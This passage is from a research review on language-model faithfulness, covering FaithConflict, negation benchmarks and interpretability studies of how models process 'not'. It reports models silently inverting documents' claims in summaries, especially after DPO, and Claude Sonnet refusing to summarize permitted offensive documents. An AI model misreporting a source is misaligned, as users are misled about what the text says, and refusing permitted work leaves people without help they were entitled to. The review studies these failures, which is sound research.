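| Safety group, after supervised fine-tuning | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Safety group, after DPO | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Capability group, after DPO | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| All groups, after DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data cut the model's score on safety benchmarks from 80.1 to 48.4 after DPO, but it reduced the safety gap by only about a fifth, from 40.4 to 32.9. DPO also widened the overall gap almost as much without the safety data (by 11.5 points) as with it (by 12.1). Safety data contributed, but most of the effect came from something else in the training. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on safety topics, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

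One possible cause is that people comparing two responses usually favor the correct one. A model trained on those choices could learn to correct false statements even when the task is to report them. That would fit the reward model's low scores for faithful reports of factual errors. It would also fit the capability gap, which grew without the safety data, though the researchers attribute that gap to stored knowledge. They also retrained a Tulu-3 model with DPO pairs in which the faithful summary was always the preferred one, and this roughly halved its gap. So DPO doesn't have to make models less faithful, and its effect depends heavily on the content of the pairs.

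### Reasoning before the summary

Another version of the test prompted models to think step by step about the document's claims before summarizing it. The gap widened for 17 of the 22 checkpoints, including Llama 3.1 70B, where it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It hardly changed for GPT-4o and shrank for the Tulu-3 models trained with DPO.

Claude Sonnet's gap stayed at about 32 points, but only because both of its rates fell sharply. It summarized 10.3 percent of the opposing documents faithfully and 42.4 percent of the confirming ones. Its written reasoning often included arguments that the document was fabricated or was misinformation, and its summaries then described the text as propaganda, parody or a thought experiment. Doubting the documents was reasonable, since the studies were made up, but a summary that calls a document fake still doesn't report its conclusion.

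Warning signs were harder to find in GPT-4o's reasoning. When it misreported a claim, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would change the claim. The three frontier models almost never misreported a claim after reasoning that they should report it faithfully.

Reasoning also made some overrides easier to notice. For Tulu-3 70B after DPO, silent inversions on safety topics fell from 46.9 to 22.3 percent, and hedging became more common across the dataset. On real health posts from Reddit, step-by-step reasoning lowered the failure rate of all seven models tested, from 40.9 to 30.5 percent on average. Reasoning therefore made most models less faithful on these templates, but that result does not hold for every model or every kind of document.

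### Refusals and invented studies

FaithGap counts a refusal the same as a silent inversion, though only the inversion misleads the reader. These results for opposing documents in the safety group show a large difference between the two.

| Percentage of summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Tulu-3 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, including disclaimers | 42.0 | 60.4 | 36.3 |
| Refusal | 46.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
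| Silent inversion | 1.3 | 14.5 | 46.9 |
| Other failures | 10.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Claude Sonnet had the largest overall gap of any checkpoint, but it almost never reversed a claim without saying so. Its users would see the refusal and could read the document themselves. For nearly half of these documents, Tulu-3 would leave its users believing that a study found the opposite of what it reported.

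Disbelief doesn't explain Claude's pattern very well either. It faithfully summarized 87.5 percent of the documents with false health and science claims, but only 25.2 percent of those expressing prejudice, which account for about two thirds of its failures. It also reported 98.4 percent of the subjective group's opposing claims as written, even though that group includes some claims that models presumably reject, such as one calling the Armenian genocide exaggerated. Claude seems to have reacted mainly to offensive content, where many people would consider a refusal appropriate. An overall FaithGap therefore depends heavily on the share of such documents in a dataset, which is 30 percent in FaithConflict.

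The documents are also unusual because they state each claim as firmly as possible and cite a large study in support, when no real study has found, for example, that the Earth is flat. The test on Reddit posts gives some idea of how models handle natural text. When asked directly for a summary, the seven models failed on between 37 and 46 percent of the 328 posts, but only 2 of the 4,592 responses across both prompts were silent inversions. Most of the failures were hedging, and some of these are debatable because "the author claims" may be an accurate way to describe an anonymous post. The posts had no true counterparts, so nobody can calculate a FaithGap for them.

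Which models did badly depended on the task. Averaged over the open-weight checkpoints, the safety gap was 30.6 points when models were asked a question about the document's conclusion and 33.0 points when they were asked whether the document supported the claim. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gap of only 1.3 points on the questions. Claude Sonnet's overall gap rose to 45.4 points, the largest in the study, when it was asked to copy the conclusion in the document's own words.

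### What developers report about newer models

The team ran the closed models in May 2026 and did not record the exact versions. They also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the alternative tasks but left both out because their outputs were empty or unusable. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic introduced in September with a *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks.

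These cards cover honesty, but the tests they describe don't measure overrides. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises, pressure to lie and "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results, the input hallucination tests, which sound closest to an override, cover cases in which the model claims to have tools it was never given or invents the content of missing inputs. They do not cover cases in which the model misreports a document it was given.

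Some honesty tests may reward the same habit that leads models to alter claims they disbelieve. The false-premise test gives credit for rejecting a false statement in the question. MASK measures whether a model under pressure will assert things it believes to be false, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was honest in 89.1 percent of cases. A model that treats reporting a claim as asserting it could do well on both tests and still be a poor summarizer. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, but a lower hallucination rate doesn't show whether the model would also report an offensive or false claim as written.

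### Why neutral data showed almost no effect

Scoring explains part of the contrast between gaps of up to 32 points and the result from Kochelka and colleagues, whose models lost only 0.049 points on a five-point scale when their data was false. On a yes-or-no measure, that drop would be a gap of about 5 points if each affected output lost one point. If each fell from 5 to 1, the gap would be about 1 point, which is close to the smallest FaithGap. Yes-or-no scoring also counts a mild change, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims", as a complete failure.

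But scoring can't account for all of the difference. If every failure lost a point or more, the average gap of 16.8 points on mathematics and plain facts would lower the average score on a five-point scale by at least 0.17, over three times the drop that Kochelka and colleagues found. The subject matter probably explains much of the rest. FaithConflict used the same templates, prompt and judge for all of its groups, yet its average gap ranged from about zero on subjective questions to 30.7 points on safety topics. Kochelka's false inputs were neutral and obscure, so they contained nothing objectionable, and the models often had no learned fact to put in their place. GPT-4o restored some true names in the altered Wikipedia texts, which involved better-known facts but also contained nothing offensive.

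The prompts also differed. Kochelka's strictly forbade changing the data, while the main FaithConflict prompt had no such rule. When Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document stated, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 20.5 points to 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3 summarized 97.0 percent of the opposing documents faithfully. For those two models, a strict prompt brings the results close to Kochelka's even on charged topics. Claude Sonnet improved only from 66.7 to 75.5 percent, and it still reported fewer than 40 percent of the claims as written on the documents expressing prejudice.

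## Testing whether models register a "not"

FaithConflict tested models on documents with claims that were false, offensive or open to dispute. A denial such as "no history of diabetes" is inoffensive and easy to believe, but a model can still miss it because its meaning depends on one short word. To find out whether that word has any effect, researchers test models on pairs of texts that differ only in whether they affirm or deny the fact.

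### Scoring pairs instead of single answers

Suppose a tester writes ten short clinical notes, each in two versions that differ only in whether a fact is affirmed or denied. In the first pair, one note says "history of diabetes" and the other says "no history of diabetes". Both come with the question "Does the patient have a history of diabetes?" The other nine pairs cover asthma, smoking and so on. The right answer is "yes" for half of the 20 items and "no" for the other half.

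A model that ignores the word "no" finds a history of diabetes in both versions of a note and answers "yes" twice. It is right about all ten affirmed notes, so it scores 50 percent on single items. But it never gets both versions right, so it scores 0 percent on pairs.

| Model's behavior | Single items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores "no" and always answers "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 0% |
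| Guesses at random | about 50% | about 25% |
| Misreads four of the ten denied notes | 80% | 60% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 100% |

If a model gets a share *a* of single items right, its pair score lies between 2*a* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and *a*. The score is at the lower limit when every error falls in a different pair. This happens when a model misses denials but reads affirmed notes correctly, so pair scoring especially penalizes the failure it is meant to detect.

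Scoring the items where "yes" is right separately from those where "no" is right can also expose a model that always gives the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) calls the lower of the two accuracies the *competence floor*. A model that always answers "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that guesses has a floor of about 50 percent. On the paper's questions about words such as "probably" and "might", the smallest Qwen 3 model was right 54.8 percent of the time, but its floor was 9.5 percent because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

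The same study shows why the denial should be in the notes and not in the question. Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3 percent on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6 percent on matching questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent. But in everyday English, someone who thinks she might come would naturally answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that she might come?", which Hasan and colleagues scored as an error. Under that reading, Sonnet was right about 82 percent of the time, so much of the drop comes from the ambiguity of the question.

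### Cues and their scope

The *cue* of a negation is the word or part of a word that signals it, and the *scope* is the part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example "I do not call customer service often", where the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". In clinical notes, the scope of "no" covers both symptoms in "no fever or cough" but only the fever in "no fever, cough for three days". A model that detects the cue but extends its scope too far in the second note will report that the patient has no cough.

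Asking a model to mark the scope of a negation tests its grasp of the output format as well as its grasp of negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the same sentences with different output formats. After ten worked examples, it copied out the scope correctly in 76.0 percent of sentences but gave the scope's last word correctly in only 32.6 percent. When asked to label every token with a 1 or a 0, it never succeeded.

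*Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) divides negation cues into separate words such as "not" and "never", prefixes such as "un-" and "in-", and words with a negative meaning, such as "deny". All three are common in medical records, where a patient can be "not responsive" or "unresponsive" and can "deny chest pain". Records also contain negations with no obvious cue. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, mention the abbreviation NAD, for "no abnormality detected", and the phrase "normal chest x-ray", which implies that the doctor found nothing wrong. Two cues don't simply cancel out, since someone who is "not unattractive" isn't necessarily attractive.

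Most negation research has used only "not", "n't" and "never". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 negation cues: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, 36 other single words and 11 phrases such as "no longer". A good score on "not" may be weak evidence of how well a model handles "unable" or "in the absence of".

### From robins to Wikipedia passages

The best-known early tests used BERT, which can fill in a missing word. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took simple sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment, such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. It would have scored 50 percent on single items and 0 percent on pairs, the same scores as the imaginary model that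 ignores "no".

The original experiment had found something similar in people. Their early brain response, about 400 milliseconds after a word, was that of someone reading an expected ending when "bird" followed "A robin is not a". The test sentences are also odd, since people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger tried a few more natural ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", and the larger version of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every negated case. Such statements are probably more common in BERT's training text.

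Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 42,867 negated sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". The researchers then trained a new BERT to fill in missing words in an artificial set of simple sentences, half of them negated. It memorized them but did badly on new ones. After further training on labeling sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly, so the model could handle negation but hadn't learned to do so from filling in missing words.

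Larger models didn't seem to handle negation any better. Truong and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." and checked whether their most likely next words were wrong answers, including "painkiller" and "medicine". The larger the model, the more often it chose a wrong answer. But a model that hadn't learned what ibuprofen is could also avoid those words, which may be why the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did best. On tasks that required reasoning from a negated sentence, most models did worse than chance, and only the latest instruction-trained models of the time did better.

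All of these sentences tested stored knowledge, with no document for the model to read. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is closer to the ten clinical notes because it gives the model a passage to read. Crowdworkers chose Wikipedia passages that contained a negation and rewrote each one in three ways. The first rewrite kept the meaning but changed the wording, such as "uncommon" to "rare". The second changed the scope of the negation, so a passage that had said selling and transporting alcohol both became illegal now said only selling it did. The third removed the negation. The workers also wrote questions about what the negated statement implied. The dataset has 14,182 question-answer pairs.

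| | Single answers correct | All four versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 47.75% | 1.35% |
| Best model, fine-tuned on the dataset | 73.26% | 42.18% |
| People | 91.94% | 81.58% |

A model that always gives the same answer scores slightly above zero on the groups, because the right answer is sometimes the same for all four versions. Part of the drop from 73 to 42 percent occurs because the model must get all four versions right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have done so about 29 percent of the time.

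Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that the best model had answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers after edits to the scope of the negation. The model was right 91 percent of the time when the edit left the answer unchanged, but only 63 percent of the time when the edit changed it. A model that never registered the edits would have scored 100 and 0 percent. So the best model registered many changes of scope but failed on more than a third of those that changed the answer.

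### Invented people and hypothetical sentences

When a model correctly answers a question about a real person, the answer may come from the passage or from the model's stored knowledge. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, removed this ambiguity by inventing people and things. They gave models the sentence "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" and asked "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" No model has stored knowledge about Zogloxians, so a correct answer has to come from the text.

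The team made 50 of these items and then changed the sentence, but not the question, in five ways:

- The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights.
- It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights.
- The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights.
- If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal.
- If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights.

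A reader can't tell from any of these sentences what the Zogloxians fought for, so the right response was to give no answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 handled the plain "did not" fairly well, but Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, didn't. All of them did much worse on "might have" and on the "if" sentences. In nearly 95 percent of the GPT-3.5 errors reviewed, the model treated the sentence as a plain statement, for example by answering "women's rights" to one of the "if" sentences.

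The researchers then used the same six kinds of sentence with real subjects. Some models, including GPT-4 with one of its two prompts, had performed almost the same whether a plain statement agreed with stored knowledge or contradicted it, so by the usual test they were faithful to their input. With hypothetical sentences, the same models made more errors when the sentence mentioned something true. One passage said that if Ryan Reynolds had made different romantic choices, he would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012. Asked who Reynolds was married to that year, a model answered "Scarlett Johansson". Another passage said that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now, and the model answered "Euro", which is true but does not appear in the text.

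Most models also scored better on hypothetical sentences that contradicted their stored knowledge than on the invented ones. A conflict with stored knowledge tended to make them decline to answer, which was correct in this test, so the higher scores probably don't reflect careful reading. Basmov and colleagues describe these answers as often right for the wrong reasons.

The test may make errors somewhat more likely, because "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" presupposes that they fought for something, and the text contains only one possible answer. Telling the models to rely on the text instead of prior knowledge raised their scores, but they still did worse on hypothetical sentences than on denials. The difference between a hypothetical and a denial matters in medicine, where "possible pneumonia" neither confirms the disease nor rules it out.

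### What newer models still get wrong

Current models handle some kinds of negation well and others poorly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether models stay consistent when a logic problem is reworded. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6 percent of 350 groups of reworded problems. It was consistent on every group about De Morgan's laws, which say, for example, that "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". But it was consistent on only half of the groups with one negation nested inside another. Letting the model reason before answering helped with nested negation but made it worse at problems with words such as "all" and "some".

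Some models have also become better at handling hedged statements. One of Hasan and colleagues' questions states that someone is "probably" going to be at a party and asks whether that is certain. On questions like this, which contain no negation and whose right answer is "no", Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 87.0 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 64.8 percent of the time. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

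Recent models still have trouble with a single "not" in a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that when "not" is added to a question the models had answered correctly, they repeat their original answer 37 to 71 percent of the time.

### One added "not" and a biased detector

A model judge that compares a text with its source has to read denials correctly too. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, using the NegHalu dataset. Each of its 1,950 pairs contains a sentence from an existing hallucination test and the same sentence with one added "not" that flips the correct verdict. In one dialogue, the source states that Bayern Munich is a football club, so a reply that they play football is faithful and a reply that they do not is a hallucination. In other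 pairs, the "not" turns a false sentence into a true one.

GPT-4o wrote the negated sentences, and three runs of the same model at different settings checked them. The researchers then read every pair that passed and corrected fewer than 30. Four small open models served as detectors. These are their accuracies on the 400 dialogue pairs, along with the score each would have had if it had ignored "not" and given both versions the same verdict:

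| Detector | Original sentences | With "not" added | If it had ignored "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.25% | 45.00% | 21.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.25% | 51.50% | 25.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.50% | 51.00% | 29.50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.50% | 49.75% | 38.50% |

All four detectors lost accuracy, but they did much better than if they had ignored the added "not". The word made them more likely to answer "hallucinated", whether or not that was correct. Across the dialogue, question-answering and summary tasks, Mistral-7B recognized 578 of the 600 negated sentences that were hallucinations but only 39 of the 600 that were faithful. This is close to always answering "hallucinated", which would score 50 percent on a balanced test. A checker with this bias could flag "no history of diabetes" as an error in an accurate summary.

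Seo and colleagues report accuracy separately for each version, but not how often a model got both versions of a pair right. Those accuracies imply that Llama-3-8B did so for between 23 and 45 percent of the dialogue pairs.

Some verdicts counted as wrong are defensible. One original sentence has Matthew Aylmer, a British admiral in the early 1700s, taking command in North America in 1783. Adding "was not" makes the sentence true, but a biography of Aylmer is unlikely to mention an appointment that never happened. Such a true denial is still an extrinsic hallucination, so there is some reason for a strict detector to reject it.

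The detectors were also small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger models. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the sentences, which could have favored its own style of negation, and some of the sentences are awkward. In a further test, the team replaced about a tenth of the negations with prefixes or indirect wording such as "hardly" and "unlikely that". Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 45.0 to 51.5 percent on dialogue and fell from 55.25 to 45.25 percent on question answering. Changing a tenth of the items could hardly cause a ten-point fall by itself, so some of the variation between runs is probably noise. More examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve results.

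### Reading a denial and learning from one

In all of these tests, the negation is in the model's input when it answers. A model can also be trained on a document that denies a claim, then be asked about the claim later without the document in its input. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Negation Neglect* and found very different results.

Researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python programming textbook. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim.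 To measure "belief", they asked 50 questions per claim and counted how often the model answered as if the claim were true.

| What the model received | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents marked as false, in the input | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents marked as false | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the same documents without the warnings | 92.4% |

When the model read the marked documents, it mostly rejected the claims, although belief was higher than with no documents. When it was trained on them, the warnings made almost no difference. Belief stayed at a similar level even after the team put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Adding the true facts, such as the name of the sprinter who actually won, lowered belief to 39.9 percent.

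Putting the denial inside the sentence worked. The team tested this on two false claims by training the model on new documents with statements such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0 percent for the claim about Sheeran and 7 percent for the other, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked open questions, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on "Brennan Holloway is not a dentist" had taught it the denial but also linked the name to the job, much as BERT linked birds to flying.

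Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the words of a document, and a document that opens with a warning still consists largely of sentences that tell the story as fact. That may explain part of the result, but Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict such documents while denying the claim. They trained a smaller Qwen model on marked documents about Mount Vesuvius erupting in 2015, together with answers that denied the eruption. This model denied the eruption and still predicted unseen documents as well as a model trained without the answers. But when the team removed those answers and continued training on the documents alone, belief in the eruption rose quickly. The researchers conclude that training favors representing the claim as true, and they leave open why.

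Models also learned claims as true when the documents labeled them fiction or gave them a 3 percent chance of being right. Some models picked up bad behavior from example conversations that came with a warning not to imitate them.

These experiments packed many documents about one invented claim into a short period of training. Ordinary pre-training mixes a claim with other accounts of the same subject, which is presumably how models learn that Harry Potter is fictional. The results apply most directly to developers who fine-tune a model on their own records. If a hospital trained a model on notes that staff had marked "entered in error", the model might learn the errors as facts and later rely on them over a correct note in its input. The same notes would be much less risky as input, because the model could use the warning when answering.

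## What happens inside a model when it reads a negation

The tests in the previous section measured only the models' answers, so they can't distinguish a "not" that had no effect from one whose effect was too weak to change the answer. Researchers can look more closely at open models by recording the numbers that pass through each layer, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes.

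### A shift in the right direction that is too small

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 648 pairs of short prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair comes with two possible next words. In this pair, "frog" is right for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. Three measures compare the logits of the two words at the end of the prompt:

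- Affirmative accuracy is the share of affirmative prompts for which "frog" has the higher logit.
- Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts for which "dog" has the higher logit.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" is larger after "not" than after "indeed".

A model can be sensitive to a negation and still get it wrong, as in this invented example:

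| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is indeed an amphibian ..." | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| "... is not an amphibian ..." | 13 | 12 | −1 |

Adding "not" took "frog" from about 148 times as likely as "dog" to 2.7 times as likely. The pair counts toward sensitivity, but the model still gives "frog" the higher probability for an animal that is not an amphibian.

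The team tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had only pre-training.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
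| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The "not" almost always moved the scores in the right direction, but about half the time it didn't move them far enough. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since even a tiny shift counts. Negative accuracy is a little strict, because "dog" is only one of many right answers and the model might have ranked "cat" above both words. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, negative accuracy rose to between 53 and 64 percent, still far below affirmative accuracy.

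### Late layers that favor the familiar answer

For the table's last column, Zhou and colleagues restricted the attention heads so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token of the input, a marker with no content. Between 64 and 80 percent of the last token's attention already goes to those two tokens, so this is a fairly mild way to switch a head off.

Switching off all attention from layer 17 onward in Llama-3.1, which has 32 layers, raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by that layer, so the change lowered it only slightly. The team concludes that some later attention heads work as shortcuts, promoting words that often appear near "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not".

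These heads explain only part of the problem, since switching them off removed between 18 and 38 percent of the errors in the six models. Those figures are probably a bit high, because the team tried every starting layer on the same prompts and reported the best one.

The shortcut seems to form early in pre-training. Across the checkpoints that OLMo-2's developers released from that stage, the model's accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then rose and leveled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50 percent.

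### Building a meaning for "not a gas"

A model could process "a substance that is not a gas" in two ways. It could lower the scores of words related to gas (*suppression*), or it could build a representation of "not a gas" and raise the scores of words that fit, such as "solid" (*construction*). Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama-3.1 and Mistral.

Information about the "not" first reaches the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a phrase was preceded by "not" from the model's activations at the end of the phrase. Around layer 14 of Llama-3.1, attention heads carry the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, and switching those heads off sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The words that the heads' output favored most included "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Later layers turn the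 general idea into specific answers. For example, after "operating systems that are not open source", one component raised the score of "Windows".

To count such cases, the team had another language model inspect the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers. It found a word related to the negated meaning in over 80 percent of examples, and a word related to the original concept among the most suppressed words in just over 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction matters more than suppression. The count probably exaggerates the difference. Far more words are incompatible with "gas" than are about gas, so a match for construction is easier to find by chance.

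### Madrid again

Yoon and colleagues used a much larger and more varied set of questions and found that models often repeat an answer after someone adds "not" to the question. Their 105,048 question pairs come from six existing benchmarks, two on facts, two on reasoning about invented people and places, and two on images. In each pair, one question is ordinary and the other contains "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?"

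Of the models tested, Gemma 3 27B repeated its correct answers least often (37 percent) and Llama 3.1 8B most often (71 percent). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the same kind, such as another city.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. Models also had favorite answers to negated questions. For example, a model whose favorite answer for capitals is "Paris" will have difficulty with "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of 44 model-benchmark combinations, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the favorite. This result may be partly circular, because repeated answers seem to count toward determining the favorite.

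### From "not" to "Paris"

To find which parts of Gemma 3 12B carry the effect of the "not", Yoon and colleagues took cases the model got right and swapped parts of its computation between the two versions of each question. If swapping a part moved the model back toward "Madrid", that part had carried some of the negation's effect.

The "not" affected the end of the prompt mostly through the words in between. In layers 8 to 11, it changed the model's activations at words such as "the capital of", and in layers 22 to 25 that change spread from those words to the end of the prompt. Swapping either step undid between 15 and 22 percent of the shift caused by the "not", while swapping the direct path from "not" to the end undid about 1 percent. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, reports a similar sequence, in which the negation first combines with the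 relation in the question.

The "not" changed the numbers at the end of the prompt in much the same direction regardless of the question's topic. The team calls the average change the *negation signal*. When they subtracted it at layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, the model gave its original answer in 42 percent of cases, up from 5 percent. The smaller Gemma gave a similar result. But subtracting the signal raised the rate only from 1 to 12 percent in Qwen3.5 9B and had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B at the layer tested, so the evidence for one general signal comes mainly from the Gemma models.

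Three changes follow the signal:

- Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some *neurons*, the individual units inside a layer, shift the preference toward a favored city such as "Paris".

Undoing the changes in just five heads and 256 neurons of Gemma 3 12B brought the original answer back in 56 percent of cases. The team describes the neurons as promoting an alternative, but another of their experiments points more toward suppression. When they doubled the neurons' changes, the probability of the alternative ("Paris") fell by about two thirds, and it became the more likely answer mostly because the probability of the original ("Madrid") fell enormously.

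When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head normally gave about 37 percent of its attention to words like "Spain". After "not", this fell to 9 percent in the successful cases and 17 percent in the failed ones. Strengthening the changes in failed cases stopped 42 percent of the repetitions in Gemma 3 12B and between 33 and 46 percent in three other models.

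These results support the idea that the correction is often too weak. They don't explain why confident answers are harder to correct. If the heads that retrieve "Madrid" were responsible, they should support that answer more strongly in the failed cases, but Yoon and colleagues didn't find this in any of the four models.

### Training a stronger correction

The team used this diagnosis to design a training method called *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to the logits and enlarges it:

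target logit = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

Here β is at least 1. The method uses the smallest β at which another answer leads the original answer by as much as the original had led the runner-up. A more confident original answer therefore requires a larger correction.

In an invented example, "Madrid" has a logit of 12 on the ordinary question and "Paris", its closest rival, has 6. Adding "not" changes these to 10 and 8, so "Madrid" still has the higher logit. The targets must put "Paris" ahead by 6, the original lead of "Madrid". This requires multiplying the shift of 2 each way by a β of 3, which gives targets of 6 for "Madrid" and 12 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 10, the same shift without scaling would have put it ahead by 2, equal to the original lead of "Madrid", so β would be 1 and the targets would be the model's own output. Training moves the model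 toward the targets and penalizes changes to its answers on ordinary questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of the factual benchmarks and compared the result with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of alternative answers, unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer, and DPO taught the model to prefer an alternative to the original. These are the results on the five benchmarks that the team didn't use for training:

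| Training | Answer changed after "not" | New answer of the right kind | Answer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Diversity is 100 percent minus the share of the most common answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model kept repeating the same few alternatives, and after DPO, almost half of its new answers were of the wrong type. ALiT avoided both problems, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

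However, the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate breakdown, the model trained with ALiT changed its answer 67.1 percent of the time when the original answer wasn't the usual favorite and 40.2 percent when it was. Any average of those two rates is below 85 percent, so the two analyses are inconsistent.

### Two accounts of the same failure

The two teams agree that models both suppress the original concept and promote something else, but they disagree about why this fails. Zhou and colleagues argue that the correction works but a separate mechanism, the late shortcut heads, overrides it. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction itself is too weak or pushes toward the wrong answer.

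Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, so the model can build a definite meaning, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, and the model can only pick one. Construction is therefore unlikely to be equally visible in both.

The accounts may also overlap, since the shortcut heads in one study and the heads that keep drawing on "Spain" in the other both keep a familiar answer available. But removing what five such heads took from "Spain" stopped only 5 percent of the repetitions in Gemma 3 12B, so they can't be the main cause in that model.

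The two teams also studied differently trained models, since one used base models and the other used models trained to follow instructions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared both kinds on statements that a city is not in a certain country. In all six base models, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers) separated true statements from false ones perfectly. Two of these models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, made little use of that information in their answers. Both answered "False" to almost every statement, and Apertus tended to rank the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. Supervised fine-tuning largely corrected OLMo 2's answers and fully corrected Apertus's.

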